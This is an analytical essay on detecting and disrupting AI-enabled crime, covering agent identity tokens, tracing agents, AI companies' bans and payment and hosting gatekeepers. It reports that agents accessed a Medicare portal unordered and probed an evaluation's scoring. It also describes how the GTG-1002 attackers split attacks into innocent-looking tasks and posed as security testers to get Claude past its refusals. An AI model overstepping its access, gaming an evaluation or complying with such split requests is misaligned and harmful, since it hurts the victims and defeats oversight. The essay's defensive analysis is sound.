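In June 2026, an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, though nobody had ordered it to. Online services generally identify users by their login, so if an agent uses a valid login, the access records may show only the account holder. A token naming both the user and the agent would show that software had acted, and would let the portal block anything the user had not permitted. It would not stop an agent that broke in without a token, though the missing token might alert the portal's staff.

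Because no human ordered these acts, tracing them could not lead to a person who had planned a crime. METR thought the Hugging Face agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. A prosecutor with perfect records would find a company that had failed to contain its test, which might support a claim for negligence but would not show criminal intent. Identifying the operator is still useful, because the operator can stop the agents, repair the damage and pay compensation. The threat of being traced would not have deterred the agents unless they cared about the consequences. They had no property for a court to take, the problem that Arbel and colleagues hope A-corps would solve.

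### Will criminals register?

The main objection to identifiers is that criminals will not use them. Supporters reply that criminals still need other people's services, which can turn away unregistered agents. Chan, Kolt and colleagues are more cautious than Arbel and colleagues on this point. They would let services limit how many requests an agent without an identifier can make, but think it should still have access.

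Refusing unregistered agents becomes more reasonable as honest users register. Suppose a service gets requests from 1,000 honest agents and 10 criminal ones, and no criminal registers. If 10 per cent of the honest agents have registered, criminals make up 10 of the 910 unregistered agents, or about 1 per cent. If 95 per cent have registered, criminals make up 10 of the 60 unregistered agents, or about 17 per cent. The service would then turn away five honest agents for each criminal one, and the honest ones could regain access by registering.

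This works only if the service can recognise an agent. Loosemore warns that some agents operate the user's own browser or phone, so a website receives the same account details and device signals as it would from the person. If the service in the example also has 100,000 human visitors and can't tell them from agents, the 10 criminals are hidden among about 100,000 visitors without identifiers, and turning them all away would close the service to the public. Loosemore therefore advises organisations to treat a login as evidence that someone controls an account, not as proof that a human is using it. They should limit risky actions whoever seems to be acting.

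Such limits would protect a bank customer whose agent has gone astray, but they would do little to help Kendall. On the chat server, Zeke Milan appears to be an ordinary member, and nothing about an email shows for certain that software wrote it. The data brokers could demand credentials before selling anyone's records, but the mixer's operators have no wish to do the same. Gong (2026) notes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that software can already control a cryptocurrency wallet and trade without opening a conventional account. A duty to check credentials has no effect on a payment system that no company controls.

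### Can investigators trace an unregistered agent?

A service may be able to work out which model an agent runs on even if the agent carries no identifier. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) does this with multiple-choice questions that look like the tests websites use to keep out bots. The questions have no right answer, but models prefer different answers. Asked 20 times to pick a colour of the rainbow, Claude-Sonnet-5 always chose blue and DeepSeek-V4-Flash always chose red. With 10 questions, the method identified the right model among 25 with an average accuracy of 99 per cent.

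They present this as something a hostile website might do to choose the best attack against an agent. Police could use it to narrow down which developer to contact. But a popular model has a vast number of users, so knowing its name brings the police only slightly closer to Kendall's extortionists.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to the customer behind it without requiring everyone to register. An investigator puts a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The company that serves the model then searches its records for the text to find the account. A rare string of words works almost perfectly when the user is not trying to hide. If the user is trying to hide, the investigator can use text with a distinctive meaning that survives rewording. The user can try to filter it out, but this makes the agent worse at its job.

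In Kendall's case, the police could have him reply to the extortionists with an invented story about why he needs more time. The agent's model would have to process the story to answer it. If the company that serves the model found the story in its records, the police could ask for the customer's name, and the company would not have to show them anyone else's conversations. The police would have to act before the extortionists deleted the agent, and they would need to approach every company whose model the agent might be using. If the extortionists ran the model on their own computer, no company would have a record to search.

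## What can AI companies detect and stop after access is granted?

A company that serves a model on its own computers can see how customers use it, so it can ban someone before a victim goes to the police. This kind of platform enforcement can catch a customer who passed every identity check and then turned to crime. But the company can act only on what the customer has already done, which may include harming someone.

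### From an automated flag to a ban

Suppose Kendall's extortionists use an agent that runs on a large developer's model. Software has to do the first screening, because no staff could read every conversation. Logan Graham of Anthropic told a congressional hearing in December 2025 that his company uses classifiers along with YARA rules, which search for patterns that security specialists associate with malicious software (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). In Kendall's case, a classifier might flag the threat to send fabricated images to his classmates. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company also gets leads from intelligence partners and public sources.

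The company then looks for other sessions and accounts that belong to the same people. These accounts and sessions may share a payment card, a network address or a set of instructions. Public posts can help too. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces six posts, each from a different X account, that match comments one ChatGPT account had generated.

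Next, an investigator reads the records and decides whether the customer is extorting someone or, say, writing a crime novel. If it is extortion, the company bans the accounts and tries to warn the victim. The agent's records contain Kendall's name and email address, so the company could reach him before he paid, though it would have less than twenty-four hours to do so.

The company can also give the police the account details and send other AI companies technical traces that would help them recognise the group. Afterwards it adjusts its automated systems to catch similar cases.

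### How linked requests reveal a divided crime

A criminal can get past an agent's refusal by splitting a crime into requests that look innocent, but a company that keeps records can connect them. Many people ask who owns an email address or how to receive cryptocurrency, but far fewer ask both on the same afternoon and also ask for a list of a stranger's classmates.

Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an extortionist, and that each of ten requests is three times as likely to come from an extortionist as from an honest user. After one request, the chance that the account belongs to an extortionist is only about 0.03 per cent. If each request counts as independent evidence, the odds after all ten are

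(1 / 9,999) × 3¹⁰ ≈ 5.9 to 1,

which is a probability of about 86 per cent. If the group spreads the requests evenly over five accounts, each account shows only two of them, and the probability for each falls to about 0.09 per cent. The company then has to work out that the five accounts belong together.

Real requests are not independent evidence. A debt collector who traces missing debtors might make eight of the ten requests for lawful reasons, so the true probability would be lower than 86 per cent. This is a good reason for the company to have a person investigate before it bans anyone.

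### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-documented case of a divided crime is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

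The attackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A human chose a target, and the system divided the attack into tasks such as scanning a network, testing passwords and extracting data. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing clients' defences. Graham added that they used many accounts, each running separate copies of the model, and used their own network to hide their location.

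In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness, write code to exploit it and break in. A human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The humans still chose the victims and decided what to steal. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret.

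Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. One of its automated systems raised an alarm, and human investigators took over at once. Over the next ten days they banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some accounts may therefore have stayed open for more than three weeks after the attacks began. A ban stops attackers from using Claude but doesn't remove them from networks they have already entered, and Anthropic found signs that these attackers had passed their access to other teams.

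Several security specialists doubted parts of this account. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have broken into their systems. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Kevin Beaumont made the same criticism and Daniel Card called the affair a "marketing stunt". Dan Tentler did not believe the attackers could get the models to do what nobody else could. The day after publication, Anthropic had to correct its claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second. It had meant thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

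Graham testified that Anthropic gave the indicators to partners, including other AI developers with which it had agreements, which partly answers the complaint about them. Those partners could look for the attackers, but most organisations could not. Anthropic's attribution to China is also hard to check. Graham cited the choice of targets, the hidden network and the attackers' working hours, which included lunch breaks and followed Chinese public holidays. A careful impostor could imitate the working hours, though the other evidence would be harder to fake.

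None of the critics showed that the attacks did not happen. Their strongest doubts are about how much Claude did without help, which matters less here than whether Anthropic could find and stop the attackers. According to its own evidence, it did, but only after the break-ins. Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, considers two weeks fast for such a complicated investigation but far too slow against an automated attacker. He also points out that much of the preparation took place inside Anthropic's systems, where the victims' security staff could not see it. Scanning leaves traces on the target's network, so the victims could have detected some of the attackers' activity, but Anthropic was much better placed to notice that the same people were attacking 30 organisations.

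### What have the companies caught?

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, published in February 2026, covers more ordinary crimes, such as romance scams and other frauds, as well as several covert influence operations, in which people hide who is behind political messages. Help Net Security adds that the frauds included fake legal services and that one case involved a harassment campaign linked to a state.

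Google can gather evidence both from serving its Gemini models and from helping companies that hackers have attacked. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malicious software. The May edition, which uses both kinds of evidence, reported that Google had found an attacker with a working exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google believed the attacker had developed the exploit with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this.

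Anthropic gives the clearest count of accounts, having analysed 832 that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and its investigators both helped find them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several of them after they had done serious damage.

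| Who used Claude | What they were doing | Known results before Anthropic stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Spying on governments and drone makers | More than 300,000 identity records stolen from one North African authority |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Data theft and extortion | More than a terabyte stolen from one technology provider |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Espionage and research into software flaws | About 50 organisations targeted, with student and citizen records stolen |
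| French-speaking hacktivist | Attacks on political parties and media | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| French advertising company | Some 70 fake news websites | At least 8,913 articles, but little response from real readers |

Microsoft's investigators had separately found the Russian group's work. Anthropic reports that the group took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices, and that Microsoft published a report on the method in July 2026.

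Most of the serious damage came from crimes that take hours. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen password-like token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. If Anthropic had needed two weeks to notice, as it may have with GTG-1002, a ban would have come far too late. The fake news network took longer to cause harm because its operators had to build the websites and then attract readers. Anthropic could see them writing the articles before they had much of an audience.

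Platform enforcement therefore seems most useful against crimes that need long preparation, such as influence campaigns and romance scams in which the fraudster must win the victim's trust. The extortion of Kendall takes about a day, so the company might not save his money, but it could still protect later victims.

### What these reports cannot show

All these figures count only the misuse that companies caught. Anthropic reports 832 bans but doesn't estimate how many such offenders there were, so we can't tell what share it caught. The count of bans is also incomplete, because it includes only accounts with enough detail for a thorough analysis. If the number of bans doubled next year, the cause might be more crime, better detection or more customers.

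Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for the September report, so they are not a random sample either. The cases are good evidence of what criminals can do with its models, but weak evidence of how criminals usually use them.

The companies also have an interest in how people interpret the results. Reporting a thwarted attack makes a company look vigilant, and reporting a very sophisticated one advertises its model. Anthropic does disclose some embarrassing facts, such as that it first learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from an outside group that investigates the Wagner mercenary organisation. The operation was already broadcasting daily on local radio. Outsiders cannot tell how many similar failures the company left out or never discovered.

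The same problem affects claims of success. Anthropic says that only one case of misuse in its September report, in which someone copied a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. This may mean that their safeguards work, that few criminals had access to them, or that those who did were better at hiding.

There seems to be no independent estimate of how much misuse companies miss, but outsiders could produce one. Suppose police and researchers identified 50 criminals who had used a company's model, and the company had already banned 20 of them. This would suggest that the company caught 40 per cent of offenders, so if it had banned 800 in total, there would have been about 2,000. The true catch rate would probably be lower, and the number of offenders higher, because criminals careless enough for the police to find are also easier for the company to find.

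To get clearer evidence of what a company can detect and stop, a government testing body could open accounts and stage harmless versions of known crimes against simulated victims. It would then record how many accounts the company banned and how long each ban took. The company would have to agree in advance but should not know which accounts were involved. The test would cover only crimes the testers thought of, but unlike a threat report, it would include the cases the company missed.

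### Returning offenders and stolen accounts

A banned offender can open another account, and the laboratories that copied Claude opened thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that resumed after OpenAI disrupted it. Anthropic has seen influence operators repeatedly switch accounts and use foreign phone numbers and services that mask their location.

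Even if the company caught each new account within a day and Kendall's extortionists had to buy another $200 identity for every victim, the expense would be trivial for them. Bans cannot deter such a group by raising its costs, but a well-timed ban can interrupt an extortion before the victim pays.

Recognising the group when it returns is therefore very valuable. Offenders often make this easier by reusing their work. Some of the influence operators in Anthropic's report kept files of political doctrine and used them almost word for word in hundreds of sessions. A company that has seen such a file once can search for it in new accounts. But the operators can rewrite the file, and a capable agent will do that quickly.

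Stolen access is harder to deal with. Business customers usually connect to a model with an API key, a secret code that lets their software use the account. Criminals search app files, websites and public code for exposed keys. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to look for keys and other secrets. A Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days.

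A thief with a stolen key can use the model for free, and his activity appears to come from an honest customer. Verifying customers doesn't prevent this, because the key belongs to someone who has already passed the check. The hacktivist in the table ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching among them to blend in with their owners' traffic. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

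When someone misuses a stolen API key, the AI company should cancel the key and warn its owner rather than ban the account, which would punish the victim of the theft. The owner may be the first to notice the problem, through an unexpected bill. Spending limits would also help, as would an alert when a key normally used to answer customers' questions is used to scan networks.

People also use stolen keys to sell cheap or criminal AI services. Security Affairs' *Google* describes Xanthorox, a combination of commercial and open-source tools that its sellers advertised as a private AI for malicious software and phishing. If such a service runs on a company's model, the company can cut off all the service's customers at once by finding and closing the seller's accounts, though the seller may switch to an open model.

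### Mistaken bans and missing records

Some honest customers look like criminals. A legitimate penetration tester makes many of the same requests that GTG-1002 made, and a mistaken ban could keep the tester from finishing a contract. Unless someone is in immediate danger, the company can reduce this risk by asking the customer for evidence before it acts.

However, a customer with evidence of honest work may still be committing crimes. One extortionist in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he had broken into, through programmes that pay researchers to report security flaws. Investigators therefore have to examine the particular attack as well as the customer's reputation.

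A mistake does more damage when the customer is a deployer. If the developer cuts off the sales-agent company because one of its customers is an extortionist, every other business that uses the agent loses it. A better response would be to identify the session, ask the company to suspend that customer, and cut off the company only if it refuses or keeps failing to respond. The developer can do this only if the company sends a customer identifier with each request, which need not reveal the customer's name.

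There is little data on how often companies make such mistakes. Anthropic publishes reports on enforcement and complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act, but they cover only certain features of Claude.ai, its consumer service. A useful report would give the number of appeals, how many succeeded and how long customers waited. Even these figures would miss people who gave up or opened another account.

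Investigators also need records, which some customers have good reasons not to want kept. A hospital, for example, might insist that the developer delete its requests immediately. A classifier could still examine each request as it arrived and block an obvious crime. But if someone stole the hospital's access key, investigators could not find out what the thief had done with it.

A company that kept only the times and types of activity in an agent's log could detect a pattern spread over several days, but often couldn't distinguish a criminal from a tester. If a customer insists on complete deletion, the developer could require stronger protection for the key, such as accepting it only from the customer's own network.

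### Sharing information between companies

Even excellent records show only one company's part of a crime. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders seldom use only one platform and sometimes use several AI models. For example, the returning Russian operation used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other video models.

Without sharing conversations, a company can give others a list of network addresses, payment details or phrases from reused instructions to search for in their own records, much as the police could ask companies to search for a planted canary. A company that finds a match should investigate before banning anyone, since many innocent people may use the same network address. If every company automatically banned customers flagged by another, one mistake could shut an honest customer out of all of them.

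Anthropic now publishes some of this information too. Its September 2026 report includes indicators for several cases, such as network addresses that the attackers used, so organisations outside its private agreements can check their own systems. This answers the complaint that Murray and others made about GTG-1002, although the attackers can also learn from the report which addresses to abandon.

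Since 2015, a federal law has given American companies some legal protection for sharing information about cyber threats. At the December 2025 hearing, Representative Shri Thanedar warned that the law was due to expire the following month and asked for a ten-year extension. Graham also wanted stronger channels between AI developers and the government.

Lee objects that this kind of sharing helps people coordinate with each other, while the attacks move at the speed of software. This is a fair criticism of emailed reports and monthly meetings. The criticism is weaker if one company's systems can automatically warn another's, and a person then reviews the match. Such warnings could have prevented an offender banned by one company from continuing with the next, if the next company took part.

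## Can payment, hosting and domain companies cut off AI-enabled crime?

Criminals can sometimes get an AI agent without any AI company noticing, but most frauds still need help from other businesses. Suppose a group uses an agent to run an online shop selling bicycles the group doesn't own. The agent can write the website and reassure customers, but the group still needs a registrar to sell it a domain name (the shop's web address), a host to put the site online, and a bank to take customers' money. Any of these companies could interrupt the fraud by refusing to serve the group, even if it knows nothing about the agent.

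### When should the law enlist a third party?

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should impose "gatekeeper liability" on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. For example, an accountant can refuse to approve a client's false accounts.

Kraakman thought this worthwhile only for serious misconduct that ordinary penalties fail to deter, and only if the third party lacks enough reason of its own to prevent it. The third party must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost and stop wrongdoers even if they try to take their business elsewhere. A bank that closes the bicycle sellers' account achieves little if another bank opens one for them.

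Penalties are unlikely to deter the bicycle sellers, who can use false names and operate from another country. The registrar and host also have little reason to investigate them. A registrar may earn only a few dollars from a domain name, so the staff time for one complaint can cost more than the registrar earns from the customer.

The seller's bank has the best evidence of the fraud, because it sees customers asking for their money back. It also has a reason to pay attention, since it must cover disputed card payments if the seller disappears. The host can look at the website, but a competent agent can make a fake shop look like a real one. The registrar knows little beyond the seller's contact details, which may be false.

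### Following the money behind spam

The best evidence on whether payment, hosting or domain companies matter most comes from studies of spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010. They followed the links to sites selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, made more than 100 purchases, and identified the bank that received the money in 76 of them.

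Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 per cent of the goods that the spam advertised. Domain registration was fairly concentrated too, since one Russian company had registered almost 40 per cent of the domains. But Levchenko and colleagues thought it also mattered how easily a seller could replace each service, and their figures from the time show that banks were the hardest to replace.

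| Company | What it can see of the bicycle fraud | Cost of a replacement | Time to get one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | Contact and payment details | Under $1 per domain, bought in bulk | Very short |
| Web host | The site and its traffic | From about $30 a month | Very short |
| Seller's bank | Payments, refunds and complaints | Set-up fees, plus any money the old bank keeps | At least five days, sometimes weeks |

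This study identified a bottleneck but did not test the effect of blocking it. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) was able to examine that effect in 40 programmes, businesses that run online shops and pay spammers a commission for bringing in customers. Twenty-five sold medicines and 15 sold pirated software. Over two years the researchers attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded. Meanwhile, companies whose brands the shops were abusing also made test purchases and complained to the card networks, which could fine the sellers' banks. The researchers obtained records of about 170 complaints.

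In all but a few cases, the seller stopped using an account within 30 days of a complaint about it. The researchers then compared the outcome of their next purchase from the same programme with the outcome when an account fell out of use without a complaint.

| Next purchase from the programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
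| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers to other banks, but the difference in the last row is small. For software, purchases stopped succeeding more often after a complaint (6 of 16 cases) than without one (8 of 44). For medicines, they stopped succeeding less often after a complaint (4 of 32) than without one (26 of 141).

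These numbers are small, and some orders may have failed because sellers recognised the researchers, but other evidence supports the result for software. In November 2011 one programme told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in an underground forum later wrote that every such programme had closed. McCoy and colleagues credit a large software company that pursued all the programmes and complained about each new account they opened. Because complaints were certain, even banks that specialised in risky customers did not want the programmes as clients.

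Changing banks can also be expensive. Banks that accept risky sellers commonly hold back 10 per cent of each seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover disputed payments. A bank could therefore be holding $600,000 from a seller that takes $1 million a month when it closes the account, and the seller might lose it all.

The sellers protected their accounts in several ways. Some telephoned new customers or demanded identity documents to keep investigators out, but these checks also drove away genuine customers. One advertiser complained that only about 10 per cent of his orders were being completed. Two software programmes kept their banks because they stopped selling the complaining company's products, since only a brand's owner could object to its sale. Others disguised what they sold. Sellers had labelled close to 90 per cent of medicine transactions correctly in 2010, but by the last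 two months of the study they were labelling nearly 70 per cent as something else, such as groceries or cosmetics.

A seller can also run its payments through another business's account. McCoy and colleagues found a programme selling pirated software through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. The US consumer protection agency, the FTC, calls this credit card laundering, and federal telemarketing rules forbid it.

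Banks may not be able to stop the bicycle sellers as effectively as they stopped pirated software. The spam programmes generally delivered what they sold and wanted customers to return, so they needed accounts that lasted. The bicycle sellers need an account only until their victims realise that nothing is coming. If a bank closes the account 30 days after the first complaint, the group may already have left with the money. Holding a new seller's revenue until customers confirm delivery would work better, but it would seriously burden an honest shop that needs the money to buy stock.

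### How quickly do sites come back?

Removing websites has produced weaker results. *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton, 2007) measured how long hosts took to remove sites that imitated banks to steal passwords. Ordinary phishing sites lasted 62 hours on average, although half disappeared within about 20 hours. One gang spread its sites over many domains and computers, and its domains lasted about 95 hours. Moore and Clayton later found that sites recruiting "money mules", who pass stolen money through their own bank accounts, survived for nearly two weeks on average. Those sites harmed banks in general, so no single bank had much reason to get them removed.

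Cutting off an entire hosting company can have a larger effect. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian host that spammers used to control networks of hijacked computers. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost overnight but returned to roughly its earlier level by the following spring.

Some criminal hosts no longer depend on one or two suppliers. In 2018, Dutch police seized the records of MaxiDed, which rented servers to criminals. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian et al., 2019) analysed these records and found that the servers came from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies. No single supplier could have put MaxiDed out of business, but its profit margins were so thin that a slight increase in costs might have.

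"Booters" are services that, for a small fee, flood a website with traffic until it stops working. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) reports that an FBI operation in December 2018 reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. The operation combined website seizures with arrests, so the seizures may not account for the whole drop.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) examined a larger international operation that began in December 2022. More than half the sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day, and all those seized in the second wave returned, typically within two days. But the returning sites attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 per cent for at most about six weeks, and the second wave had little effect.

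Booters could set up new websites quickly, but they depended on existing customers, who had to find the new address and trust it. Takedowns therefore harm an illegal business with regular customers more than they harm the bicycle sellers, who can link a new advertisement to a new site and find new victims.

### What does the law require of gatekeepers?

American law gives online services little reason to act against customers who break the law. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul argued that Twitter, Google and Facebook had aided the group by letting it use their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously held that offering the same service to everyone and failing to remove terrorists did not amount to knowingly giving substantial help to the attack.

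The Court took a similar approach to copyright in March 2026. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers who repeatedly downloaded music illegally. According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, Cox had received more than 160,000 notices about infringement. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment. As Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains, a provider is now liable for contributing to infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it, so knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough.

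Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected to such a narrow rule. Congress had protected internet companies from copyright claims if they met certain conditions, such as having a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. She thought companies facing no realistic prospect of liability would have little reason to meet those conditions. She relied instead on the general law of aiding and abetting the Court had discussed in *Taamneh*, according to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*.

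Both decisions help a host that sells the same service to everyone. They don't settle whether the host of a fake shop is liable for fraud, because one concerned terrorism and the other copyright. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects hosts from most civil claims over what their customers publish.

Payment companies are more exposed, because the government can sue them for their own conduct. The FTC (2024) alleged in a complaint that the payment company BlueSnap had knowingly processed payments for fraudulent sellers for years, and had kept several accounts open for a deceptive debt-relief business between 2016 and 2021. BlueSnap and two executives settled for $10 million.

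European law relies more on notices. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it can become liable if it learns of the material and doesn't act promptly. Hosts must give people a way to report such material, but the Act doesn't require them to search for it. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed that payment firms should refund customers deceived by someone impersonating their bank. Under the deal, an online platform that was warned about fraudulent material and didn't remove it could have to compensate the payment firm.

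The UK's rules go furthest. They cover authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most victims up to £85,000, usually within five business days. The sender's and recipient's firms share the cost (Ramsey, *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*). Victims do not have to prove that either firm knew about the fraud.

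| Place | Company | When it may have to pay | Can it benefit by not looking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Internet provider, for copyright | It encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it | Yes |
| United States | Payment processor | It knowingly served fraudulent sellers | Sometimes |
| European Union | Web host | It knew of illegal material and failed to act promptly | Until somebody notifies it |
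| European Union, provisional agreement | Payment firm | A criminal impersonated the customer's bank | No |
| United Kingdom | Sender's and recipient's payment firms | A criminal tricked an eligible customer into a transfer | No |

Sharing the cost gives the recipient's firm a reason to look for criminals among its own customers. Cavaglieri, in *Nationwide refunded 85% of fraud losses*, reports that in 2024, before the duty began, £3,132 of every £1 million paid to the worst firm's customers came from scams. If all those scam payments qualified for full refunds, the firm would now owe half, or £1,566, which may be more than it earns from handling the £1 million.

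### Has the UK's refund duty reduced fraud?

The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the duty, commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy Frontier Economics. Ramsey reports the main results, published in 2026. The consultants estimated that the duty prevented nearly 35,000 scams a year. They found that the reimbursement rate rose from 54 to 65 per cent across all victims and reached 97 per cent for claims that the scheme covers.

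Fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest, as one would expect if the duty gave careless firms a reason to improve, though firms with unusually bad results often improve anyway. The evaluation found no evidence for some banks' prediction that customers would become careless if they expected a refund. In the first year, firms rejected only 3 per cent of claims on the grounds that the customer had taken too little care, according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims*.

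The evaluation's most prominent figure, £73 million a year, is less clear. The evaluation calls it the net benefit to consumers from better reimbursement and reduced fraud together. On that description, some of the £73 million is money that criminals still stole and banks then repaid. LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year* (2026) quotes the description but presents the figure as a fall in losses.

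Figures from UK Finance, which represents the banks, appear to contradict the evaluation. APP losses rose by 19 per cent in 2025, to £576.4 million. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) reports that losses rose by another 22 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, to £316 million. The number of cases rose by 25 per cent to 138,345.

Part of the explanation is that Frontier Economics counted scams when they happened, whereas UK Finance counts them when the bank closes the claim, which can be much later. UK Finance's figures also include larger claims and business accounts that the duty does not cover, as The Paypers' *UK Finance* explains. The duty may also have prevented some fraud while other causes pushed the total up. If there were another 138,345 cases in the second half of 2026, the estimated 35,000 prevented scams would equal about an eighth of the year's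 total. That reduction is worthwhile but too small to reverse the recent increase.

The duty has worked more clearly as compensation. In the first year, firms returned £173 million, which the regulator said was 88 per cent of the losses in the claims it counted. Only about 188,000 of the 269,000 reported claims were eligible, according to The Paypers' *UK banks pay GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims* (2026). The scheme excludes card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency, so it would not help someone in Kendall's position. Even when a victim is refunded, the fraudster keeps the stolen money unless somebody freezes it in time.

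Banks want technology and telephone companies to share the cost. UK Finance says that 58 per cent of APP cases in the first half of 2026 began online. Banks would gain from this arrangement, but their argument fits Kraakman's test fairly well. A platform can examine an advertisement for the fake bicycle shop before anyone pays, while a bank may first learn of the fraud when the victims complain. The online cases accounted for only 33 per cent of the losses, though. Cases that began by telephone or text message accounted for another 33 per cent, despite being only 16 per cent of all cases.

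### What does AI change?

An agent can quickly build a new shop when a host removes the old one. To see how much this helps the criminals, let *L* be the time a service lasts before a company cuts it off and *R* the time needed to replace it. The share of time the fraud can operate is

*L* / (*L* + *R*).

The average phishing site lasted 62 hours in 2007. If a group needs two hours to replace a site that lasts that long, it has a site online about 97 per cent of the time. If an agent cuts the replacement time to two minutes, that figure rises to almost 100 per cent. The improvement is small because replacing a website was already easy.

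If a criminal group's bank account lasts 30 days and takes 14 days to replace, the group can take payments about 68 per cent of the time. If an AI agent cut the delay to two days, that would rise to 94 per cent. Faster replacement would therefore help criminals most against payment cut-offs, the control that has worked best.

These replacement times are only illustrations, and no one seems to have published a measurement of how much agents have shortened them. An agent can complete an application in minutes but can't make the bank approve it sooner. It could instead apply to many banks at once and keep spare accounts ready. One of the medicine programmes that McCoy and colleagues studied already had accounts at four banks. Banks would be more likely to notice the multiple applications if they shared warnings about suspicious ones.

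AI may also make fraud more convincing. In a Barclays survey, 78 per cent of UK adults said that advances in AI had done so, but the survey did not measure how many scams succeeded because of AI. UK Finance's figures show that cases of unauthorised payment fraud fell by 17 per cent in the first half of 2026, while cases of authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose. UK Finance thinks that better security is pushing criminals towards persuading customers to make the payments themselves. AI could help with that, but the figures do not show how much of the increase it caused.

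Cryptocurrency gives criminals a way around the banks. Spam sellers tried Bitcoin in 2012 after losing their card accounts, but it reportedly did little for them. Many more potential victims now own cryptocurrency, and extortionists can choose people like Kendall who certainly do. Some companies can still intervene. An exchange that converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money can refuse a suspicious customer, and companies that issue stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, can often freeze those tokens. Mixers exist largely to make such intervention harder.

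Agents can also make payments themselves. Gong describes x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay for digital services in stablecoins. If a host accepted such payments without identifying its customer, the bicycle sellers' agent could rent a new server without a bank card. The police would then lose one of the more useful records for tracing the group.

Forecasts for agent payments deserve some caution. PYMNTS's *Why It’s Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) repeats a prediction, from an article by the head of an identity-checking company, that the market for AI agents will reach $236 billion by 2034. Even if the prediction is correct, we could infer little about crime from it, because most of those agents would presumably work for honest customers, and they could carry credentials that make their payments easier to trace.

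### Crimes that pass no gatekeeper

Some crimes require no payment from a victim. The attackers in the GTG-1002 campaign wanted information, so no bank could have stopped them by refusing to process their profits. A saboteur who uses an agent to disable a factory may only want to cause damage.

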